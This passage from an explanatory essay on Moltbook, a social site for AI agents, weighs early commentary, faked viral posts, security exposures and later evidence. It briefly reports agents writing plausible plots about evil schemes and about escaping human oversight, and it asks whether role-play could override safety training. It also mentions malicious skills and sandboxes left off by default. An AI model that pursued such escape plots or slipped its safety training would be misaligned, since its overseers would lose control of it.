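Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote *Welcome to Moltbook*, found most of the posts boring and the security terrible, but was glad the site existed. He thought people would learn how groups of agents behave and fail while the agents were still too limited to do much harm. Everything was happening in the open and mostly in English. He expected most of the damage to fall on people who had knowingly taken the risk, and thought the spectacle would alert many others to what agents could already do.

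Alexander similarly argued that if AIs were going to behave strangely, it was better for people to see it while they were "still silly lobster-Redditors" that someone could easily shut down. He also questioned whether safety training would hold, since some agents were writing fairly convincing imitations of evil plots. If they became more capable, they might stop before doing anything harmful, or playing the role might override the training that restrains them in ordinary chats. Moltbook's plots never got far enough to settle the question.

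One good objection to the rehearsal argument is that some of the people harmed were not willing participants. The open database exposed the email addresses of people who had only signed up for a planned product, and the agents' owners could not have known that the site lacked basic access rules.

A rehearsal is also useful only if people learn from it. Piper (2026), in *Moltbook shows we won't pull the plug*, drew a pessimistic lesson about human behavior, treating the episode as a sign of how readily people let agents run. At the conference where Altman spoke, Mike Krieger of Anthropic said most people weren't ready to give AI full control of their computers, but thousands of enthusiasts had already done something close to that. People seem to have learned the lesson only partly, since OpenClaw's sandbox was still off by default in version 2.0.

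### "This post was faked, so nothing was real"

After the first exposures, some writers generalized from a few viral posts to the whole site. An AI wrote the summary for NDTV's *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots*, stating that the platform "had mostly human posts" and dating its launch to January 2024, two years too early. In ArtReview, a critic argued that Wiz's count of owners confirmed that "nothing happens on Moltbook that hasn't already been prompted", though Wiz had not counted the instructions those owners gave.

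Viral posts aren't a random sample, so the share of fakes among them doesn't show how much of the site was fake. Suppose a site has 10,000 posts, and people faked 100 of them. If one in ten fakes goes viral, but only one in a thousand of the other posts does, there will be about ten viral posts of each kind. About half of the viral posts would be fake, even though fakes made up only 1% of the site. These numbers are invented, but people who fake posts usually design them to spread, so the effect is likely to be strong.

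Exposing fakes gave readers a good reason to distrust the next dramatic screenshot, and it showed that Karpathy's example was weak evidence on its own. To judge the rest of the site, people needed evidence about ordinary posts, such as their speed and repetition.

Some odd stories also held up when checked. The economist Tyler Cowen received a message from a bot looking for work. In Marginal Revolution's *My Free Press column on Moltbook*, he reports that the story is now verified and that the bot's owner apologized and explained what had happened. It would have been wrong to assume the message was a hoax because others were, though this doesn't show that the bot acted without instructions.

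### "Agents wrote it, so they meant it"

The alarmed reading assumed that an agent that wrote a post also meant it. Even if an agent had written every word of a post about escaping human oversight, it might only have been producing text that suited the forum. Mollick told Huamani that an agent asked to post on Moltbook will write something like "a Reddit comment with AI tropes associated with it". A novelist can write a murderer's confession without planning a murder, and what a language model writes can have even less connection to what it later does.

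Better evidence of intention would be an agent that kept pursuing the same aim in other settings, when nothing in its instructions or recent input suggested that aim. Moltbook produced very little such evidence. Eudaemon_0's campaign for private messaging came closest, but the campaign promoted an app belonging to the agent's owner.

Agents that don't mean what they write can still do harm. Whether they have real intentions matters for predicting what they will do next, but it matters less for deciding whether to give them a password.

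### Why the mood changed so quickly

Many people were reacting to other people's reactions. Ma reports that Musk's singularity remark was a response to Karpathy, who was responding to a screenshot. Screenshots could be copied in seconds but could take hours to check. They usually leave out the rest of the thread and always leave out the owner's instructions. A writer who investigated the samaltman story had a screenshot of the agent's supposed confession but couldn't find the original on Moltbook. Traders on a prediction market gave a 64% chance that a Moltbook agent would sue a person by the end of February, while posts on X claimed that one already had.

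People had a financial incentive to post before checking. Token owners needed attention to raise the price, sellers of agent software wanted customers, and popular accounts on X could earn a share of advertising revenue. Exposing a fake could also attract a large audience, so the same incentives helped the backlash spread.

Alexander and Mowshowitz formed different impressions partly because the site was changing from one day to the next. Alexander published his first survey on 30 January, when the top post was a competent coding report. Mowshowitz first looked on 31 January, found the front page full of cryptocurrency promotions, and wondered whether he had come too late.

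Headlines exaggerated the swing between alarm and dismissal. On 6 February Fortune ran an Associated Press story by Huamani under a headline about agents that "plot to overthrow humans". The Answer Detroit ran the same story as *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook*. Both versions contained the subheading "Skynet is not here, experts say", but a reader who saw only the headlines would have thought the two outlets disagreed.

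People's existing views of AI also shaped what they saw in Moltbook. The technologist Perry Metzger compared it to a Rorschach test. But some readers changed their minds. After reading Alexander's survey, a commenter who had generally been skeptical of AI dangers surprised him by wanting the agents destroyed. The agents' cute, relatable behavior had frightened the commenter more than the usual arguments about powerful AI.

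### Which early judgements held up

Later studies mostly supported narrow, checkable judgements, such as the writer Rohit Krishnan's finding that agents kept returning to the same few subjects. They gave less support to broad claims about what Moltbook "really" was.

| Early judgement (2026) | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents are "self-organizing" (Karpathy, 30 January) | Little support. Agents founded many projects but rarely sustained them, and most discussions stopped at one comment. |
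| The software is a security nightmare (Karpathy, 30 January; Marcus, by 2 February) | Supported for flaws, attempted attacks and malicious skills. No one has documented a theft caused by a Moltbook post. |
| Agents connect only superficially (Alexander, 2 February) | Supported. In 85.6% of threads with comments over forty days, nobody replied to a comment. |
| Agents keep repeating the same subjects (Krishnan, early February) | Supported for repetition. About a third of messages in Holtz's sample were exact duplicates, though the site also had dozens of smaller topics. |
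| Moltbook may be a fad, but OpenClaw is not (Altman, 3 February) | Mostly supported. Weekly active agents fell by more than nine-tenths, while OpenClaw kept growing. The forum was still receiving about 10,000 posts a day in October. |
| The posts were human puppetry (MIT Technology Review, 6 February) | Supported for some famous posts and campaigns. Li's timing data can't establish the share for the whole site. |
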